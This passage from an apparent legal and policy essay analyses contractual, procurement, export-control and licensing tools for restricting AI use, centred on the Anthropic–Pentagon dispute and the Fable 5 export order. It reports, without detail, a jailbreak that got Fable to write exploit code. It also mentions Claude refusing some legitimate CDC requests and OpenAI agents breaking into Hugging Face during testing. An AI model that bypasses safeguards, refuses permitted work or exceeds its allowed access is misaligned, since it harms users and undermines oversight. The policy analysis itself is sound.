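> 4. The Developer must pay the Institute's reasonable legal costs.

Few firms would sign a contract that instead named "anyone whom a breach may harm" and so let millions of strangers sue for unlimited damages. They would more readily accept a single institute that can seek only an injunction, and the institute would have few losses to claim as damages anyway. It would still have to convince an American court that the harm is irreparable. The clause should state that a breach would endanger the public and that preventing this is one of its main purposes. This statement does not bind the court, but it helps show that the parties meant the institute to be more than an incidental beneficiary.

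Paragraph 3 deals with time limits. Some states, including New York, do not let parties agree, before a breach, to extend the period for suing. A new promise each year avoids this problem, because a false certificate in 2031 starts a new period even if the firm first broke the ban in 2027.

The clause does not give the institute a better claim than the developer would have. If the developer tricked the firm into signing, the firm can generally use that as a defence against the institute too. Given the *Astra* ruling, a similar clause in a US government contract should state the outsider's right expressly, though the government also has its own disputes procedure.

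## Selling to a government that sets its own terms

A supplier can put the same bans in a contract with a government as in one with a company, but it has much less power to enforce them. The US government has contractual rights that private customers rarely have, and it can use its public powers against a supplier. For example, it restricted exports of Anthropic's models in June 2026, while the two were in court over a military contract.

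### The powers of a government customer

Standard federal contracts let the government cancel at any time, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong, which is called termination for convenience. Suppose an agency cancels a $10 million contract after the supplier has done $4 million of work. The supplier can claim the $4 million and the reasonable costs of closing out the work, but not the profit it expected on the other $6 million. A private customer that cancelled in the same way would normally owe that profit too.

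Many federal contracts also let the government order changes to the work. The supplier has to comply, and can argue about the price afterwards. The standard terms for commercial products are an exception, because they require both sides to agree to any change.

Tillipman explains that a contractor must typically keep working while it pursues a claim under the Contract Disputes Act, and that the remedy is usually money. In the running example, the developer could close a private firm's account the same day it discovered that the firm was designing a pathogen. If the customer were a government laboratory, the developer might have to keep supplying the model and claim damages later, for a breach that cost it almost no money.

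The Pentagon often buys new technology through "other transaction" agreements, which cover research, prototypes and some production. These fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchases, and outside the Contract Disputes Act. The parties can negotiate almost any term, including a right to suspend access or fast arbitration. But if they leave out a disputes procedure, the regulation does not supply one.

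Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, also by Tillipman, describes how the starting terms depend on the way an agency buys:

| How the agency buys | Whose terms apply at the start |
|---|---|
| As an ordinary commercial product | The supplier's standard terms, including its usage policy |
| As an add-on to software it already licenses | The terms of the existing licence |
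| From a catalogue run by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency | Whatever GSA negotiated, which the agency ordering the product can rarely change |
| Through a fully negotiated procurement | Terms the agency and supplier agree, usually after a slow process |
| Through an "other transaction" agreement | Whatever the parties negotiate |

Suppliers routinely restrict government use of their products. The restrictions are harder to trace when an agency uses a model through another company's product. The Pentagon uses Claude on classified networks through a system made by the software company Palantir, so some of Anthropic's rights there may depend on a commercial agreement that the government did not sign.

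### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed history of the dispute, most of it uncontested. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, made a two-year "other transaction" agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

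Anthropic's military usage policy was looser than its public one and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could choose and attack a target without a person's approval.

The two bans were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, and could not switch it off after delivery. At first, the Pentagon did not treat the bans as a security risk. It had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting.

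In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with an "any lawful use" clause, which bars a supplier from forbidding any use that the law allows. In a memo of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required the clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days. He also told the department to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Tillipman reads this instruction as covering safeguards built into a model as well as contract terms.

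Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI allowed forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and stop it from working with the military's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

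The government then excluded Anthropic in three steps:

- At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some others got six months to phase it out.
- About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.
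- On 3 March he signed formal designations under two different statutes. The Pentagon then gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

The formal case against Anthropic rested on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the official negotiating with the company, called it an "unacceptable national security threat". Two days later, on 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

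### The wording OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Hegseth's announcement. Sam Altman later admitted the deal was rushed, and by 2 March he had published amendments after protests from users and employees. OpenAI has published only extracts, so the comparison below is incomplete.

| | What Anthropic wanted | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" |
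| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if lawful | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare, even if lawful | Use subject to existing law and a 2023 Pentagon directive |
| Technical control | None over Claude Gov after delivery | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own safety software |

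The first version of OpenAI's agreement barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with the legal authorities it listed. An official could have argued that any written rule made monitoring constrained. The amended version, which Tillipman quotes, bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service.

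The word "intentionally" makes the ban depend on the purpose of a search. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map the contacts of a suspected foreign spy, and it produces profiles of 200 Americans who once emailed him. Because the analyst was looking for a spy, the Pentagon could say it had not intentionally used the system for domestic surveillance, even though the 200 people lost the same privacy. Tillipman warned that the word might nullify the prohibition unless the contract defines surveillance to include such foreseeable results or sets rules for handling them.

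The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could either reinforce the contract's ban on surveillance or limit the ban to what the law already forbids. Suppose an agency buys location records from a data broker and asks the model to reconstruct the movements of everyone in a city, and its lawyers conclude that this is lawful. The contract would forbid the project under the first reading but permit it under the second. Tillipman considers the second more likely, because the rest of the published text relies on legal authorities that the government interprets. That reading would leave the gap that worried Anthropic, since a ban that follows existing law cannot cover surveillance that the law fails to address.

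The weapons terms have the same weakness. The Pentagon directive they cite requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later, looser directive would not loosen the contract. The published text gives the directive's date, which offers some support for this reading, but the wording that would settle the question is not public.

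Repeating the law in a contract still has some value. Washington Technology notes that OpenAI generally could not sue over a violation of someone else's Fourth Amendment rights, which protect people against unreasonable searches. It could treat the same conduct as a breach of its own contract. OpenAI says it could then terminate the contract, though the surveillance would already have happened.

OpenAI's technology may give it more protection. The company says it has full discretion over its safety software and that its cleared staff are involved in the deployment. If so, it has more practical control over military use than Anthropic had, although the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic was that a company should not have such control. The published terms do not cover what happens if the software blocks a lawful use.

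In July 2026 OpenAI stated its position more firmly, claiming that its contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders cannot check this claim without the full contracts.

A supplier that wanted a stronger ban on surveillance could propose this:

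> 1. The Government must not use the Model for Domestic Surveillance, even where the law allows it.
> 2. Domestic Surveillance means collecting or analysing information about identifiable people in the United States without a court order that covers them. It includes information the Model produces while doing another task, unless the Government deletes it within 72 hours.
> 3. If the Supplier objects to a use, an Arbiter with the necessary security clearance must decide within 14 days. The Government must suspend the use until the Arbiter decides, unless the Secretary certifies in writing to the Arbiter that lives depend on the use.

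The Pentagon would probably reject paragraph 1, since it refused a similar exception from Anthropic. But a supplier could add the other two paragraphs to a ban worded like OpenAI's. The definition would cover the 200 profiles, and the arbiter could rule before much harm occurred. To know when to object, the supplier would also need some way to learn about disputed uses, such as access to summary records.

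### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts because Congress requires challenges under one of the statutes to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026, but the D.C. Circuit ruled against it, two to one, on 25 September. The National Law Review summarises the appeals court's reasoning.

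| | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of title 10, from 2010 | Section 4713 of title 41, from 2018 |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
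| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes, and the government had no good reason to suspect one | No |
| Less drastic measures | Hegseth never properly considered them | He could reasonably choose a clean break |
| Notice and a hearing | Anthropic should have had them before the exclusion | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Reason for the exclusion | Punishment for public criticism | Refusal of an essential contract term |

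The different definitions of "supply chain risk" explain part of the result. Lin held that Congress had written section 3252 to deal with covert acts such as planting malicious code, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The appeal court agreed that she had reasonably found no hostile intent, but it held that a company can "manipulate" a product without meaning harm, and that Anthropic does so when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks.

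Judge Karen Henderson dissented, relying on the principle that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the items before it. A park sign that bans "cars, lorries and other vehicles", for example, probably does not apply to a child's tricycle. Because "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", she would limit it to deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that openly enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked.

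Henderson has the better argument about the text, since the majority's reading makes the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" nearly redundant. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the majority as defining "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which every software supplier does to its own product. The government must still find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that milder measures are not reasonably available, but the majority readily accepted both findings here.

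The courts also drew different conclusions from similar evidence. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem and that nothing suggested malice. The D.C. Circuit concluded from refusals of this kind that Anthropic's restrictions could stop Claude from doing what government users wanted. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's concern that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

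Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that by then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude Gov after delivery. Its remaining concern was that Anthropic might train unwanted behaviour into a later version. Lin found that the Pentagon and its contractors tested each new model before using it, and that the government never explained why those tests would miss such behaviour.

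The rulings on free speech are harder to reconcile. The appeal court reasoned that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when the company refused its terms. Lin pointed to Michael's memo, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press as one reason the company had become a greater risk. The memo makes it hard to believe that the contract dispute was the only motive, though Michael also cited the company's refusal to drop its restrictions.

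The president had ordered agencies to cut off Anthropic, and Lin's ruling bars those that complied from carrying out his orders. It also strikes down Hegseth's ban on unrelated business with Anthropic, which the government admitted had no statutory basis. But the Pentagon need not buy Claude, and its designation of Anthropic under section 4713 still stands. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the exclusion as a current obligation.

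That duty covers products used "as part of the performance" of a federal contract. It is unclear whether the ban applies when a contractor's accounting software runs on Claude and its accountants also prepare invoices for the Pentagon. Some contractors may remove Anthropic's products entirely to avoid the question, which would give the designation some of the effect of the wider ban that Lin struck down.

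The appeal court's ruling also creates a dilemma for other suppliers. A ban written only into a contract is hard to enforce against the government, but if the supplier builds the ban into its model, the government can treat the model as a supply chain risk. The majority's reasoning could apply to OpenAI's safety software, and even to training that stops a model from helping to make biological weapons, if the Pentagon decided that such a safeguard endangered its work.

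### The petition to the full court

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could be applied to every government contractor. It also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the statute's rules on notice, that the ruling conflicted with earlier decisions on fair procedure, and that the panel had ignored evidence of retaliation.

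The government opposed the petition on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly important legal questions, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The full court had not announced a decision by early December 2026.

Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and federal appeal courts grant few such petitions, but the dissent and the breadth of the ruling make this petition stronger than most.

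Judges may also hesitate to interfere with the Pentagon during a war. In April the same three judges had refused to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes their view that Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", which they weighed against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active conflict.

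### Should a supplier be able to limit lawful military use?

The case for the government begins with accountability, because voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but not the chief executive of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute was the only group to file a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that officials answerable to the public must decide how to conduct a war, and that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

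This argument applies whatever one thinks of Anthropic's two bans. Another supplier might forbid the use of its model to defend a particular ally, or change its policy after gaining a new investor. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a ban. Lin treated this as an offer to relax the restrictions. Even so, an officer facing an incoming missile does not have time to wait for a supplier's permission.

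The argument justifies refusing to buy a product with restrictions, and perhaps keeping it out of weapons systems that other contractors build, but not punishing the supplier for declining a sale. Anthropic did not try to stop the Pentagon from using a competitor's model. It was also in a good position to judge whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the government benefits when a supplier admits that a product is not ready. Michael himself said that part of the risk was that AI models can behave unpredictably.

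Punishing one company also affects others that were not part of the dispute. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the exclusion, and trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. A company that sees a competitor lose its government business for insisting on a term will be less likely to insist on one itself, even when the term would protect soldiers from a faulty product.

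The D.C. Circuit answered that an ordinary cancellation citing the same security concerns would have damaged Anthropic's reputation just as much. The majority noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. But a cancellation would have ended only the Pentagon's own contracts, while the designation also forces other companies to stop using Claude in their defence work. Anthropic estimated that the full set of exclusions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, though part of that estimate concerned measures that Lin has since blocked.

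These positions conflict less than the public argument suggested. Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to insist on "any lawful use" and the supplier free to refuse, and the two can then part without a contract. Parting is harder when the military already depends on the product. Tillipman cites a report that commanders had come to rely so heavily on Claude that the administration would use government powers to keep it if Anthropic tried to withdraw it. Before the military comes to depend on a system, both sides should therefore agree on a transition period with a firm end date, during which the existing restrictions stay in force.

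### Contracts in place of legislation

Tillipman's main objection applies equally to Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's. In both cases, a company and the government negotiated in private over domestic surveillance and lethal force, which affect people who had no say. A public backlash did get OpenAI's surveillance clause changed, and Altman published the new terms on social media, but users and employees are unlikely to organise a campaign over every amendment.

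Contracts also leave the government free to choose the least demanding supplier. Altman told his staff that he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." If four companies offer equally good models and three ban mass surveillance, the Pentagon can buy from the fourth. A statute banning mass surveillance would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought.

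The law already limits the government, whatever its contracts say. The Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act apply to a search by AI as they do to any other search. But courts have not settled how these laws apply to many new uses, and people who never learn that an agency has watched them can rarely bring a case. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely enough to intercept their messages. A new statute would therefore need to give an inspector general, a special court or a similar body access to the records and the power to act on them.

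Legislation has disadvantages too. Congress may take years to act, and it might authorise the very uses that Anthropic refused to support.

The government has also considered extending its approach to civilian agencies. In March 2026 GSA had a draft clause that would require suppliers to permit any lawful government purpose and stop AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of a supplier's discretionary policies. If a civilian laboratory asked a model to redesign a virus for lawful research, the supplier could not rely on its usage policy to make the model refuse. A supplier should check whether GSA has since adopted or changed the draft before relying on its standard commercial terms.

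In October, The Vanguard USA mentioned a Senate bill on incident reporting by large AI suppliers to the Pentagon. Such reports could reveal failures that the public would otherwise never hear about, but a reporting duty would not determine which military uses are acceptable. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. Such a law could ban specific uses directly and protect suppliers from exclusion solely for declining a contract term.

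## Using government permits and export licences

A contract binds only the companies that agree to it, but a permit system binds companies whether or not they agree. The activity is unlawful until an agency allows it, even if the agency only has doubts or has not finished its review. The agency can attach conditions to the permit and inspect the holder. It can also change or withdraw the permit without the holder's agreement, within the powers the legislature gave it.

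### How the United States licenses a nuclear reactor

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nobody may operate a nuclear power plant without a federal licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now decides who gets one. An applicant can ask for a construction permit first and an operating licence later, or for a combined licence covering both, as Southern Nuclear did for two new reactors at its Vogtle plant in Georgia. The process has five main parts:

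1. **Application.** The company describes the site, the design, its finances and its emergency plans.
2. **Safety case.** The company must show how the plant would behave in accidents such as a broken coolant pipe. NRC staff question the analysis and publish their evaluation, and a separate committee of experts reviews major applications. People who live nearby can ask for a hearing.
3. **Conditions.** The licence sets limits on temperature and pressure, and deadlines for repairs. If an emergency generator fails, for example, the operator may have 72 hours to fix it before it has to start shutting the reactor down. Southern Nuclear also had to complete 398 inspections and tests before it could load fuel into the first new reactor.
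4. **Resident inspectors.** The NRC normally stations at least two inspectors at each plant. The operator must give them the same access as regular employees, and staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived.
5. **Amendment.** The operator can make minor changes alone but needs approval for anything that alters the licence's technical limits or raises the risk of an accident more than minimally. The NRC can impose changes too. A year after the Fukushima disaster of 2011, it ordered every American plant to prepare extra backup equipment.

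The resident inspectors resemble the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed, except that a reactor operator cannot negotiate or withdraw the inspectors' access.

NRC reviews used to take about four years but have become faster:

| Review | Began | Finished | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined licence for the two Vogtle reactors | March 2008 | February 2012 | 47 months |
| Staff safety review of NuScale's small reactor design | March 2017 | August 2020 | 41 months |
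| Staff safety review for TerraPower's construction permit in Wyoming | May 2024 | December 2025 | 18 months |

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. Licensing is only part of the wait for a new reactor. The first new reactor at the Vogtle plant entered commercial service in July 2023, more than 11 years after the NRC approved it.

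The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bills applicants by the hour. Its standard rate for the 2025 fiscal year was $318, so a review that took 100,000 staff hours would cost $31.8 million. The applicant's own costs are much larger. In 2015 the US Government Accountability Office put the cost of developing a reactor design and getting it certified or licensed at up to $1 billion to $2 billion, though this includes engineering that a careful designer would do anyway.

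### Export licences for AI chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods need an export licence, and for which destinations and buyers. It also sets a review policy for each kind of application. Under a "presumption of denial" it normally refuses a licence, while under "case-by-case" review it may grant or refuse one. BIS can therefore open or close a market without a change to the statute.

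US policy on exporting Nvidia's chips to China changed repeatedly. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within earlier limits on sales to China, but in April 2025 the government told the company it needed a licence for that chip too. In August the government began granting licences after Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of its revenue from the sales. On 8 December Trump announced that he would allow sales of the more powerful H200, and a comparable chip from AMD, in return for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra (2026).

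BIS measures a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly its speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, compared with about 2,400 for the H20. Within nine months, the government went from restricting the H20 to considering sales of a chip nearly seven times as powerful.

The new policy took effect on 15 January 2026. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. The applicant must certify, among other things, that:

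- the sales will not delay any order from an American customer or take factory capacity away from chips for Americans
- shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the number sold for use in the United States
- the buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample of the chips in the United States before export

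If Nvidia had sold 1 million H200s to American customers, for example, it could ship at most 500,000 to China and Macau. The policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must first pass through the US. They then face a 25% import tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government collects its share this way.

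*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but none had shipped. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, although the Pentagon already listed it as a Chinese military company. Alibaba was cleared to buy 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

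An export licence does not oblige a company to sell the chips or the destination country to admit them. China also restricted imports, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland by 17 November. That day, Nvidia announced without giving a reason that it had stopped shipping H200s and related licensed chips. It had sold $2.4 billion of these products to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The January policy was still in place in early December, while members of Congress were trying to add tighter chip controls to the annual defence bill.

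**Rented computing power.** A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may be able to rent one in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously advised that the export rules did not cover providing computing power, because the customer received no goods, software or technology (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). A rule in force since 19 November 2026 largely reverses this for AI chips. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a company headquartered in China access to a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

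That threshold equals about 760 H200s. A cloud company cannot avoid it by spreading the work over several linked data centres, because the rule counts their capacity together. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts renting them to such customers. BIS would find such a change of use much harder to detect than a shipment.

**Smuggling.** AI chips are small, valuable and easy to resell, so people smuggle them even though wilfully breaking the export rules carries up to 20 years in prison. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York alleged that about $2.5 billion of servers had gone to a buyer in Southeast Asia, and that at least $510 million of them had been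 diverted to China within a few weeks. They also accused the defendants of setting out dummy servers to deceive inspectors.

The Texas case rests on guilty pleas, while the New York figures come from an indictment. Neither shows how many chips reach China in total. On 23 November BIS put the Singapore company Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian firms on its list of restricted buyers. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months before Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure.

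### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the government used export law to restrict access to AI models for the first time. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, Commerce ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both, including those it employed. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

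The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, or a way past the safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic had refused a government request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

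Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. It later reported that every model it had tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a specified export, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce had often used such letters for chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never this broadly.

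After Bloomberg published the letter, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the two provisions Commerce had cited. The first provision deals with military-intelligence uses linked to a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. Yet the order covered nearly all foreigners, and Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. The second allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

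It is also doubtful whether using a model counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But a French student in Boston who asks Fable a question gets an answer without seeing the weights, so the weights may not have been released. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests it thought existing law did not cover such access.

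Commerce could reply that rivals can extract a model's abilities through distillation. It could also argue that an individual answer is controlled technology if it contains information necessary to build, say, a cyberweapon, although the order covered the models themselves, not dangerous answers. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, found the legal framework plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review, which had the letter, was more sceptical, and its analysis of "release" is more convincing.

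The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Such challenges are hard to win because Congress has exempted export controls from most of the ordinary rules for reviewing agency decisions. The Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement a week later, which left little reason for a court to rule on the question.

The US government let selected US organisations use Anthropic's Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* quotes a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who said Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity.

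Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

The outcome resembles a permit with conditions, but no statute defines those conditions. The published terms set no test for the next model to pass and have no end date. The government's main threat is to send another letter. The order got a safeguard strengthened in 18 days, which would have mattered if the jailbreak had been as serious as Sacks claimed. The order also deprived American security teams of the models during that time.

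The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

### Proposals to license frontier AI

Rozenshtein concluded that if the government wants to switch advanced models on and off, Congress should set the standards and the procedure. By late 2026, several competing proposals differed on who has to act before a model is released.

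The Ban Superintelligence Act would require developers to get a federal permit to work on "advanced" AI. A new department would define "advanced" and inspect developers' systems (Wilkins, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, 2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal's outline for a National AI Charter Act would require every AI company to have a charter and high-risk systems to be approved before release, but it does not define "AI company" (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026).

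Anthropic's draft bill would let developers release AI models unless the Commerce Department persuaded a federal judge to stop them. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Senators were negotiating another bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

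If tests leave real doubt about whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, a permit system bars its release until the developer resolves the doubt, whereas Anthropic's bill lets the developer release it unless the government can prove the danger.

Permits are most justified where the harm would be irreversible and fall on outsiders, as in an epidemic. They also protect cautious developers from rivals that skip the same precautions. But a permit required only for release could come too late, because a model can cause harm during testing, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A training permit would apply before anyone knows what the model can do, so its conditions would have to cover security, testing and the power to shut the model down.

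One objection to licensing AI is that it has no agreed safety standard like those for nuclear reactors. NRC rules require emergency cooling that keeps a reactor's fuel cladding below 2,200°F, because engineers know how the metal fails. Anthropic acknowledged after the June order that the AI industry could not even agree on how to rate a jailbreak. One reply is that American regulators licensed early reactors case by case, before they adopted general design criteria in 1971. An AI agency could likewise begin with things an inspector can check, such as whether the developer has secured the weights. This answers the objection for requirements that can be inspected, but the decision to allow a release would still depend heavily on officials' judgment.

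**Permits can favour incumbents.** A $50 million permit would cost a company with $50 billion in revenue 0.1% of that revenue, but it would cost a company with $100 million half. Legislators can exempt small companies. Anthropic's framework, as Baker Botts describes it, would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. But a small developer with a dangerous model would also be exempt, so a threshold based on the model would be safer.

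Large companies can also influence the agency. The government allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip in China after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive. Congress addressed a related problem in 1974 by splitting up the commission that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A separate AI agency that had to publish the reasons for its decisions would be harder to influence privately, though companies could still do it.

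AI can advance a long way while a permit review is under way. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold during an 18-month review. A statute can set a much shorter deadline, and inspectors can start work while the developer is still training the model. But if a model gets automatic approval at the deadline, an understaffed agency will let through models it has not examined.

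**Activity moving abroad.** Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, was among those that could reproduce the Fable demonstration in Anthropic's tests, so withdrawing Fable did not deprive attackers of that ability. A country can require permits for foreign models sold in its market, but sales permits do not cover models that anyone can download. Chip controls can slow developers elsewhere, though smuggling and rented computing power weaken them. A full solution would require agreement between states. Until then, national permits work best for abilities that only the leading models have.

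### A permit for the pathogen example

A statute could combine the reactor system's advance review with some of the speed of the June order:

> 1. Nobody may give others access to a Covered Model without a permit from the Agency.
> 2. The Agency must decide within 60 days of receiving the Model and its test results. It may take up to 60 more days if it publishes its reasons. Nobody may release the Model before the Agency approves it.
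> 3. The permit holder must block requests to design pathogens and give the Agency's inspectors the same access as its own safety staff.
> 4. The Agency may suspend a permit at once if it finds an imminent danger. It must give the holder written reasons within three days, and a court must review the suspension within 14 days if the holder asks.

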